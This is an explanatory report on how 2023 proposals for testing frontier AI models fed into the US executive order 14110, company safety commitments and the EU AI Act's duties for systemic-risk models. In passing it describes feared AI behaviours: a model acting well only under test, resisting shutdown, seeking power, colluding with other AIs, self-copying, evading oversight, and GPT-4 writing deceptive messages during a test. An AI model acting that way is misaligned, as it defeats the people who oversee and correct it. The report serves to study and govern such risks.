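# From the 2023 model evaluation proposals to frontier AI testing laws

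## What the 2023 proposals asked governments to require

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In 2023 that meant systems like OpenAI's GPT-4, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can help with tasks from homework to writing software. Their abilities come from training rather than being programmed one by one, so developers find out what a model can do by trying it. A company can therefore produce a model that is good at planning a cyberattack or explaining how to make a pathogen without intending to, and perhaps without noticing.

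During 2023, researchers at AI companies and policy institutes proposed testing the most capable models for abilities that could do extreme harm, and using the results to decide whether a developer trains a model further or releases it. Two papers did the most to develop this proposal. In May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) described the tests and when to run them during a model's development and deployment. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and various universities and institutes. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described the legal measures that could support such tests. Seven people co-wrote both papers.

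Lawmakers have since taken up parts of these proposals. The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, followed in 2025 by California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which New York rewrote in 2026. Illinois has passed SB 315. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A US executive order of October 2023 lasted until January 2025, and a new federal order on testing followed in 2026.

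### What the tests look for

In this field, an evaluation is an empirical check of a model's properties. By 2023, developers already evaluated their models for bias, truthfulness, toxic language and the copying of copyrighted text. Shevlane and colleagues wanted to add tests for much larger harms, such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or political disruption on the scale of a war between states.

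A dangerous capability evaluation checks whether a model can do something that could cause harm of that size. The paper lists nine capabilities, without claiming that the list is complete: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation (a model's ability to break out of its environment, earn money and run copies of other AI systems). These capabilities are dangerous for different reasons. A model that can help make a bioweapon is dangerous because a malicious person might ask it to. Situational awareness is a model's ability to tell whether it is in training, under test or in real use. It is dangerous mostly because a model that has it could behave well only while under test.

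A propensity evaluation checks whether a model tends to use its capabilities harmfully. The 2023 papers use the terms "alignment" or "controllability" evaluations. Warning signs include pursuing long-term goals nobody gave the model, seeking power, resisting shutdown, and colluding with other AI systems against human interests. Shevlane and colleagues also include whether a model resists malicious users' attempts to access its dangerous capabilities.

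On this view, developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if capability tests alone show that it could cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses the model or that the model itself goes wrong. A developer who still wants to release such a model then needs very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance from propensity tests that the model will behave as intended. A law that requires only capability tests can therefore identify the models to worry about, but it leaves out the propensity tests needed to justify releasing one.

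Some of this testing already existed. ARC Evals, then a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later the independent organisation METR, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. During the GPT-4 tests, it had the model write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. Google DeepMind was running a game in which a language model had to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

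Failing to get a model to do something dangerous is weak evidence that it can't, especially if the evaluator only typed in a few questions and got refusals. GPT-3 had been around for many months before researchers showed that it did much better on some problems when prompted to reason step by step. Elicitation is therefore an important part of testing. It means using better prompts, tools or further training to bring out a model's full abilities. Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously in order to find its flaws, is important for the same reason.

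Propensity is even harder to evaluate. A chatbot's statement that it has no objection to being shut down doesn't show how it would act if it had a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown, and a model with enough situational awareness might behave perfectly until then. Shevlane and colleagues expected this to be the most difficult part of the programme, and recommended that researchers eventually also study the internal processes that produce a model's behaviour.

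### When to test, and who should do it

Under the proposals, a developer evaluates earlier and smaller models before a large training run and tries to forecast what the larger one will be able to do. It repeats the tests at intervals during the run. If the results are worrying enough, it delays or pauses the run. It can then find out why the problem arose, change the data or training method, or train a smaller model than planned. Shevlane and colleagues also advise companies not to promise customers or investors a particular model on a particular date, because such a promise makes pausing expensive.

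The next step is an assessment before release, which covers whether to release the model and under what restrictions. The paper suggests that regulation could set a minimum length for this period, including the time that outsiders get with the model. An auditor who gets access only a few days before launch cannot do much. Release should be gradual, and testing should continue afterwards, because users discover things that the developer did not, and developers keep updating models and connecting them to new tools.

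In a single sentence that is still relevant, the paper adds that testing could also be required before internal use, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without any public release. The example is a coding assistant for AI researchers that can slip subtle vulnerabilities into the code it writes. A rule that applies only to public release would not cover this use.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (Shevlane et al., 2023) calls for three groups to take part in testing. The developer's own staff are indispensable because they know the model best and have the deepest access to it, though the paper suggests that the testers report to the company's leaders and not to the team that built the model. Outside researchers should get access to study what interests them. Independent auditors should also evaluate the model, to inform a judgement about whether releasing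 it is safe, though the paper acknowledges that there were few such auditors in 2023.

### What the authors wanted from governments

The paper ends with four requests to policymakers. Governments could track dangerous capabilities through a formal process in which developers report their evaluation results. They could invest in the supply of outside evaluators. For highly capable models, they could require external audits of both the model and the developer's risk assessment. They could also write the evaluations into the regulation of AI deployment and make clear that developers should not deploy models that pose extreme risks.

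The paper presents its proposals as options that governments "could" adopt, and many of its authors worked for companies that such rules would bind. The proposals are nevertheless strong. The last would forbid releasing a model whose assessed risk is too high. Elsewhere the paper goes further, describing "mature governance regimes" in which a risky training run might need approval from an auditor or a regulator.

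Anderljung and colleagues identify three difficulties for regulators: dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and models spread. One of their examples of spread is LLaMA, which Meta offered only to approved researchers in February 2023 but which was on public websites within about a week. If all three hold, regulating only the eventual uses of AI, in hospitals or police stations, comes too late, and the law also has to apply to developers.

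"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" proposes three building blocks. The first is a process in which experts from industry, academia and civil society write safety standards that can later become legal requirements. The second is visibility for regulators, through disclosure and reporting duties, audits and whistleblower protection. The third is a way to make developers comply. The mildest option is voluntary certification, which the paper describes as probably insufficient. A supervisory authority could also publicly name offenders, fine them, or in serious cases keep them out of the market.

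The most severe option is a licence, which a developer must obtain from the government before starting an activity, whereas penalties apply only after a developer has broken a rule. A deployment licence would work roughly like the approval of a new drug. A development licence would apply earlier, and the argument for it is that some of the danger arises before deployment, since thieves can steal a model before release and staff use it internally well before then. The paper's precedents are experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate even for test flights, and the US register of people who handle the most dangerous pathogens. Anderljung and colleagues think licensing is justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate, and they say that imposing it on the models of 2023 might have been excessive.

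They also suggest possible release conditions. If the assessment finds no severe risk, the model would face no extra restrictions. If the assessment is inconclusive, the developer would monitor the model closely for a period such as 12 months. If the model has some severely dangerous uses and some safe ones, the developer would release it with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers. If severe risks remain that the developer cannot reduce with enough confidence, it would not deploy the model, would guard it against theft, and would consider deleting it. Their example is an assistant that can design a new pathogen capable of causing a COVID-scale pandemic and order its manufacture without human help. After release, the developer would repeat a lighter assessment regularly, perhaps every three months.

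### The authors' own doubts

The 2023 papers themselves contain arguments against putting their proposals into law that year. Anderljung and colleagues describe the evaluation methods of the day as early. Among other shortcomings, the methods were not standardised, relied on the evaluator's judgement, and did not strongly indicate whether a model had a dangerous capability. They therefore warn that premature government action could "risk ossification". Tests written into a statute in 2023 might remain binding long after they had stopped measuring anything useful. They also worry about rules that entrench the largest companies, regulators who depend on those companies for expertise, and governments that abuse the power to decide who may build AI.

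Shevlane and colleagues also warn that once passing a test has consequences, developers have a reason to train models to pass it, and they mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Better tests would not solve this problem. Even honest developers who only discard the models that fail could, over time, select for models that look safe under test. The paper proposes that evaluators keep some tests private, which is in tension with the wish for published standards.

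The science of safety evaluations had not got very far, at least in public. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and classed nine of them as work on safety evaluations. Companies do not publish everything, so nine is a minimum.

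One reply to the ossification worry is that a law does not have to name the tests. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that governments begin with broad principles, have regulators and third parties watch closely how developers apply them, and write more specific rules as knowledge improves. This approach gives developers less certainty about what the law requires and makes enforcement more expensive. They openly state that it also assumes regulators can judge whether a company's practice is adequate even when those regulators could not have written the rule themselves. That may be difficult for regulators with few expert staff. Without close oversight, companies would be left to interpret vague principles for themselves.

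### Which models a law would cover

A law about frontier models needs a way to identify them, preferably before training starts. Anderljung and colleagues define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) still uses this definition. But it is circular as a legal test, because nobody knows whether a model fits until someone has evaluated it. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge this problem and disagree among themselves about the alternative.

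The simplest suggestion in the 2023 proposals is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. Computation is counted in arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP. Developers plan these amounts carefully because computation is expensive, so they know in advance whether they will exceed the threshold.

A rule of thumb gives the total:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

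Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. The 6 comes from the work per parameter for each token: about two operations to run the token through the model, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. Take an invented model with 300 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

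That total is between the two thresholds that matter most in practice. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk (its term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models) above 10^25 operations. Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10^26 as an example, a run they expected to cost around $100 million or more in computation alone, and the US executive order and California's SB 53 used that number. The invented model therefore exceeds the European threshold but not the American one. To reach 10^26 at the same size, its developer would have to train it on about 56 trillion tokens.

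A compute threshold is best used as an easy first filter. Its weakness is that developers keep finding more efficient techniques, so the same number of operations produces a better model each year. A model below the threshold in 2026 may be more dangerous than one above it in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold by formula over time. They also note that someone could take an openly released model from just below the threshold and train it further. The number of models above a fixed threshold also keeps growing. An analysis on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the European law, cites estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, at which point the threshold will no longer single out the most advanced ones.

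### The same ideas as voluntary promises

Companies adopted parts of the programme before any legislature did. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). In the text of the commitments, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), they promised internal and external red-teaming, with attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. They also promised public reports on each significant new release. The promises applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, and none of the eight commitments obliges a company to hold back a model that does badly in testing.

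The companies intended the promises to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. A White House official quoted in KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* called them a bridge to where policy needed to go.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), published in September, supplied the missing release condition. It was the first of what are now usually called safety frameworks, which are developers' written policies on how they assess and limit severe risks. The policy sorts models into levels, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, with stricter precautions at each higher level. The company would pause training or delay release if it became able to build stronger models before it could meet the precautions for them. The document credits ARC Evals and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the May paper, so its connection to that paper is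 unusually clear.

A week later ARC Evals (now METR) published its own account of the idea, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It presents such policies as practice for later laws, in which developers would work out which tests to run and how to respond to the results, and not as a substitute for regulation. The organisation made that last point more sharply a month later, after readers complained. The paper also allows a developer to continue past its own limits if it believes its rivals are about to do something worse, provided it says openly that its work is no longer safe. The reasoning is understandable, but this exception makes a developer's promise depend a good deal on what competitors do, which is the usual argument for making everyone follow the same rule.

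Governments then encouraged other companies to follow. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records that Britain encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the policy archive AGORA keeps a copy of. The text commits them to assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework by the following summit in France. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

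As written, that is the strongest of the measures proposed in 2023, and the signatories included a Chinese company, Zhipu. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments only "as appropriate", and no one can penalise a company that ignores them. Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the May paper, welcomed the pledge in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but said that regulation would obviously have to accompany it. Companies did write the documents, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve companies.

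### Eight ideas to follow into the laws

1. Who is covered: which models or developers a duty binds, and whether compute, capability or company size picks them out.
2. Capability tests: a duty to check whether a model can do something that could cause extreme harm.
3. Propensity tests: a duty to check whether a model tends to use its capabilities harmfully.
4. Timing: whether the duties apply before and during training, before release, after release, and before internal use.
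5. Release condition: a rule that forbids releasing a model whose assessed risk is too high.
6. Outside scrutiny: external evaluation, in which independent people test the model itself, or a compliance audit, in which they check whether the developer followed the law or its own safety framework and may never touch the model.
7. Reporting to government: whether officials receive the test results, a summary, or only news of accidents.
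8. Enforcement: penalties after a breach, or a licence that a developer must hold before it trains or releases a model.

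## The 2023 US executive order: reporting test results to the government

Reporting to government was the first of the 2023 ideas to become a legal duty. On 30 October 2023, five months after Shevlane and colleagues suggested a formal process for reporting evaluation results, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can bind private companies only where a statute gives the president that power. The main dispute about this order was whether any statute gave him the power to impose its requirements on companies.

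Section 4.2 is the most important part of the order for testing. It required the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on their most powerful models, including how those models performed in safety tests. Most of the order, which is nearly 20,000 words long, deals with other matters, such as civil rights, workers and the government's own use of AI.

### Which models it covered

The official text, *Executive Order 14110* in the Federal Register (2023), calls these models "dual-use foundation models". Such a model learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (for example, by predicting the next word of a text, with no human labelling). It has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across a wide range of contexts. It also performs very well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.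 The order gives three examples:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in many kinds of target;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples of dangerous capabilities, three of which match the order's list, partly in the same words. The order adds radiological and nuclear weapons and leaves out their fourth example, highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals. The May paper listed nine capabilities. The order's three are only examples, so a model with another dangerous capability could also meet the definition.

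Section 4.2 separately lists the kinds of test results that companies initially had to report. This list doesn't quite match the definition.

| Capability in the 2023 papers | In the order's definition | In the first list of results to report |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Biological only |
| Cyber-offence | Yes | Yes |
| Deception, or evading human control | Yes | No |
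| Self-proliferation | No | Yes |
| Persuasion and manipulation | No | Unclear |
| Political strategy, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness | No | No |

The list may or may not cover persuasion. It includes the use of software or tools "to influence real or virtual events", which could mean a propaganda campaign or just an AI system that operates other programs.

A model meets the definition even if its developer releases it with safeguards against misuse, so the developer could not avoid reporting by showing that its chatbot refuses to discuss pathogens. This follows the May paper's advice to assume someone will misuse a model when judging how dangerous it is.

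The order's definition, like Anderljung and colleagues', is circular as a legal test, so the order required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions and keep them up to date. Until the Secretary set them, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the July paper's example figure.

For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the interim threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. The order went beyond the July paper, which had deliberately left out narrow models, even dangerous ones, on the grounds that more targeted rules would suit them better. The lower threshold also fits awkwardly with the order's own definition, because a model trained mostly on DNA may be far too specialised to work "across a wide range of contexts".

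Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The interim threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, and it applied to clusters in a single data centre with very fast connections between the machines. At that speed, a cluster would need a million seconds, or a little under 12 days, to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs are slower because machines don't work at their theoretical maximum throughout. Officials would still have learned from these reports where a run above 10^26 operations could take place.

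### What companies had to report

The order required companies to report any current or planned work on training such a model, and how they protected that work from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. Finally, companies had to report the results of red-teaming and any steps they had taken to reduce the risks.

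These duties applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a covered model, so officials would hear about a large training run before it started. They also covered models kept for internal use, because they did not depend on release.

The duty to report red-teaming results was limited. The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, after which companies would report how their models did in tests based on those guidelines. Until then, companies had to report the results of "any" red-teaming they had conducted on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools, and self-replication, so a company that had run no test on biological weapons had no result to report in that area.

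Section 4.2 also did not require anyone outside the company to test the model, and it set no condition for release. A company could have told the Commerce Department that its model gave substantial help with a biological weapon, released the model the next day, and still complied. In July 2023, the companies had voluntarily committed to internal and external red-teaming, but the order required them only to report results. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) is therefore only partly right to describe the order as codifying those commitments.

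Some critics described a stronger rule than the one in the text. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told a House subcommittee hearing on the order in March 2024 that developers would have to submit to red-teaming run by the government (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024). Section 4.2 does not provide for that. Twenty state attorneys general read the section as a duty to conduct tests under federal rules. The reference to NIST's guidelines gives their reading more basis, but the order still demanded information about tests rather than the tests themselves.

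The order did more to build up the government's own expertise. It directed NIST to start work on benchmarks for evaluating and auditing dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. It also directed the Department of Energy to develop tools for checking whether a model's outputs could pose nuclear, biological, chemical or other threats.

### The survey and the proposed rule

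The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose the reporting duty. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that agencies had compelled developers to report vital information, "especially AI safety test results", but did not mention a survey. Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* connected the announcement to the survey only after the Bureau described the survey in September.

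That description came in a proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, which would have turned the single survey into regular reporting:

1. Each quarter, a company would email the Bureau if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do so within six months.
2. The Bureau would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them.
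3. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit them. It would have seven days to answer any further questions that the Bureau asked to clarify them.
4. A company with nothing new to report would confirm this every quarter, and could stop after seven such quarters in a row.

The questions would cover the three subjects listed in the order and an open-ended fourth, which was other information about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. The Bureau presented the fourth subject as part of the order's mandate, although the order did not list it. Officials could have used it to ask about matters that the first list of test results left out, such as whether a model tends to deceive its users.

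The proposed rule also changed the thresholds for clusters, raising the required connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the condition that the machines be in one data centre. A separate survey would cover biological models. The rule counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, the same convention behind the "two operations per parameter" in the usual rule of thumb.

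The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds and would have had to report. It noted that "all or virtually all models in use" had needed fewer than 10^26 operations. As of September 2024, the rule would therefore have applied mostly to models that did not exist yet.

Alan Estevez, who headed the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in the Bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) that the reports would help the government understand the capabilities and security of the most advanced systems. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called the proposal a "promising first step" in its comment, *BIS rule for establishment of reporting requirements*.

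Business objected mainly to the work involved. The Bureau had estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, or about 333 hours each if there were 15 of them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's main business lobby, replied that its members thought this estimate too low. The Chamber asked for the reports to be annual, confidential and exempt from freedom of information requests. It did not challenge the Bureau's legal authority in its comment.

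### Whether the president had the power

Others challenged the order, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. The Act's best-known powers let the president require manufacturers to fill government orders first (Title I) and pay to expand production of goods needed for national defence (Title III). Presidents use the Act routinely, and Donald Trump had used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to increase the production of medical supplies. Biden's order used it to collect information from companies, even if they had no government contract.

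The most detailed objection came from Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission who worked for the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. In his written testimony for the March hearing, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson, 2024), he pointed out that the order did not specify which provision of the Act it relied on. The most likely one was section 705, which lets the government collect information from industry. Officials mostly used that section to find out where production needed to expand. Chilson argued that reporting duties would not produce more AI and might discourage companies from building it.

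Chilson also argued that the Act was for emergencies and that there was none, because the United States already led the world in AI and the order itself described progress as rapid. Senator Mike Rounds made the same point about emergencies in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024). Nancy Mace, who chaired the hearing, added that AI would not go away, so the new powers had no natural end. Chilson thought a later president could use the reasoning behind the order to demand secrets from companies in any new field.

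The order's defenders at the hearing mostly replied that somebody had to act. Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, complained that this Congress had passed 31 laws, half of them to name post offices. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution said that the president had turned to the Act because Congress had not legislated. This may be a good political defence, but it does not answer the legal objection, because inaction by Congress could not give the president this power if the Act did not.

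The Bureau gave a better answer six months later in its proposed rule, which quoted section 705. That section lets the president obtain information by "regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" where necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. It expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The Bureau argued that makers of military equipment, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the government needed to know which models would be available to them and whether those models were reliable and secure. It said the government also needed to prepare for enemies who might use such models to develop weapons.

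This largely answers the argument about emergencies, because the power the Bureau quoted does not depend on an emergency. Chilson's argument about the Act's purpose is harder to dismiss. Asking whether a chatbot makes it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon is less obviously a survey of an industry than asking how many companies are training large models. To justify including it, the Bureau had to argue that the answers might show a need for investment in countermeasures. No court appears to have ruled on the question while the order was in force.

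Critics also worried that the information could be stolen. Mace reminded the hearing that hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email account the year before, and warned that a list of the most powerful AI systems and computing clusters would be a target list for foreign spies. The Act prohibits the government from publishing what it collects under section 705, unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence, but this prohibition doesn't prevent theft.

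### Revocation, and what remained

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he told officials to review what agencies had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his own AI policy. The next federal order on testing, in June 2026, made review voluntary.

The rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2024, when AGORA collected its copy of *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The Bureau appears never to have finalised it, so the quarterly reports never began. It is unclear whether the Bureau formally withdrew the proposal.

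Some companies answered the January 2024 survey. The Bureau wrote that it had collected information this way, and its proposed rule made allowance for companies that had already completed the survey. The Bureau did not name them, and no company's answers appear to have become public, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies replied, which tests they had run, or whether officials used the results.

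The Defense Production Act remained in force after the order ended. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which was refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, thought that Hegseth probably meant Title I, a far more coercive power than the information-gathering that Republicans had called overreach under Biden. He added that Biden's use of the Act had made it harder for an AI company to argue that the law doesn't apply to AI at all.

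## The EU AI Act: a legal duty to evaluate models with systemic risk

Unlike the US order, the European Union's AI Act requires companies to test their most capable models. This duty is in Article 55 and has applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that don't comply. Most of the Act concerns products that use AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. Lawmakers added the rules on models late in the drafting.

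### How a law about uses came to cover models

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set conditions on "high-risk" uses, such as marking exams or assessing creditworthiness. For example, the provider had to test the system before selling it, using measures that suited its purpose. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so the draft did not apply to one until somebody built it into a product such as a recruitment tool. The duties then fell on the tool's maker, who might know little about the model.

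The Council, which represents the member states' governments, tried to close this gap in its position of 6 December 2022. The position would have extended the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes, and left the Commission to work out the details. A provider could have avoided the requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith.

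Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, writes that policymakers decided to cover large language models after ChatGPT's launch. The launch made the question urgent, but national ambassadors had agreed the Council's text 12 days earlier, on 18 November 2022. After the launch, lawmakers began to regulate the model itself, regardless of how customers used it.

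The European Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 covered "foundation models" of any size, meaning models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Before putting one on the market, a provider would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and to document those it could not remove. It would also have had to assess qualities such as safety and predictability, for example through model evaluation "with the involvement of independent experts".

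By the autumn, negotiators were discussing two tiers, with light duties for most models and heavier ones for the most powerful. France, Germany and Italy objected in November. They argued in a joint paper that the risks lay in applications of AI and not in the underlying technology, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, documents describing what a model can do and where it fails, and would face no sanctions at first. France had a promising AI start-up to protect in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha.

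The December 2023 deal kept the two tiers and made the duties binding. But the three governments got part of what they wanted, because a developer can use a code of practice to show that it complies. Parliament's reference to independent experts no longer appears in the article on testing.

| Text | What it covered | Testing | Independent testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | AI systems, by intended use | High-risk systems, before sale | None for models |
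| Council, December 2022 | General-purpose systems with possible high-risk uses | High-risk rules, adapted later | None for models |
| Parliament, June 2023 | All foundation models | Models, before release | Given as an example |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Foundation models, through codes of conduct | No binding duty | None |
| Deal of December 2023, as enacted | Models with systemic risk | Models, at no fixed time | Only in a recital |

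### Did the 2023 papers influence the wording?

Parliament's committees approved the wording on model evaluation on 11 May 2023, and Shevlane and colleagues published their paper on 24 May, so the published paper cannot be the source of that wording. No public drafting document appears to cite that paper or the July paper by Anderljung and colleagues. The ideas were in circulation, and several of the same people may have been talking to both companies and lawmakers, but that is a guess.

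Better evidence supports a different route, from the White House through the G7 to the Act. Recital 110 of the Act lists the risks that lawmakers had in mind. (Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but impose no duties.) The recital attributes the list to "international approaches", and much of it closely follows the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries published on 30 October 2023. The G7 code took much of its list from the commitments that seven companies had made to the White House that July. All three texts mention lower barriers to developing weapons, then cyberattacks, then the use of tools, then models that copy themselves, partly in the same words.

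So European law did draw on the companies' own promises. Shevlane and colleagues may well have influenced those promises, since some of them worked for the companies, but no public evidence proves this influence.

The EU's compute threshold only resembles the one in the July paper and the US order, and is a tenth as high. A clearer personal connection came after the Act became law, when Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the May paper, helped draft the code of practice that explains how to comply.

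### Which models have systemic risk

The Act's definition of systemic risk, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, sets three conditions. The risk must be specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the field advances. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model.

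This definition is much wider than the extreme risks of the 2023 papers, and it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives as examples easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and discrimination or disinformation at scale. People now disagree about which of these the EU should pursue first. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bertuzzi that the Commission must not spend its enforcement resources only on cyberattacks and loss of control. Researchers who work on catastrophic risks would mostly start with those two risks.

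Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, as measured by appropriate tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission designates it because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, models above this threshold include GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

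The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and must do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The threshold was still 10^25 in the July 2026 text on the Commission's *Article 51* page.

Annex XIII lists seven criteria for designation:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computation used for training, or stand-ins for it such as cost and energy;
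- the kinds of input and output, including biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use the model;
- the number of registered end users.

These criteria partly make up for the weakness of a compute threshold. A small model that is unusually good at hacking, or at working for days without supervision, could fall below the 10^25 threshold and still be designated. The European Commission has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive when it considers the models behind AI agents. The Commission first has to find out about such a model, and its description of the Scientific Panel says that the panel's 60 independent experts can alert it.

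Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks once its model meets the capability condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". Because developers plan their computation in advance, they should often have to notify the Commission before training ends. A developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but it must prove this. If the Commission designates a model as having systemic risk on the basis of Annex XIII, the developer must wait six months before asking it to reconsider, and must give new reasons. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

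The notification has to show that the model meets the condition. It does not have to include the results of any tests for dangerous capabilities, which the US order did ask for.

### The four duties

Article 55 gives developers of models with systemic risk four duties:

1. Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, the EU's term for red-teaming.
2. Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use.
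3. Record serious incidents and possible remedies, and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.
4. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

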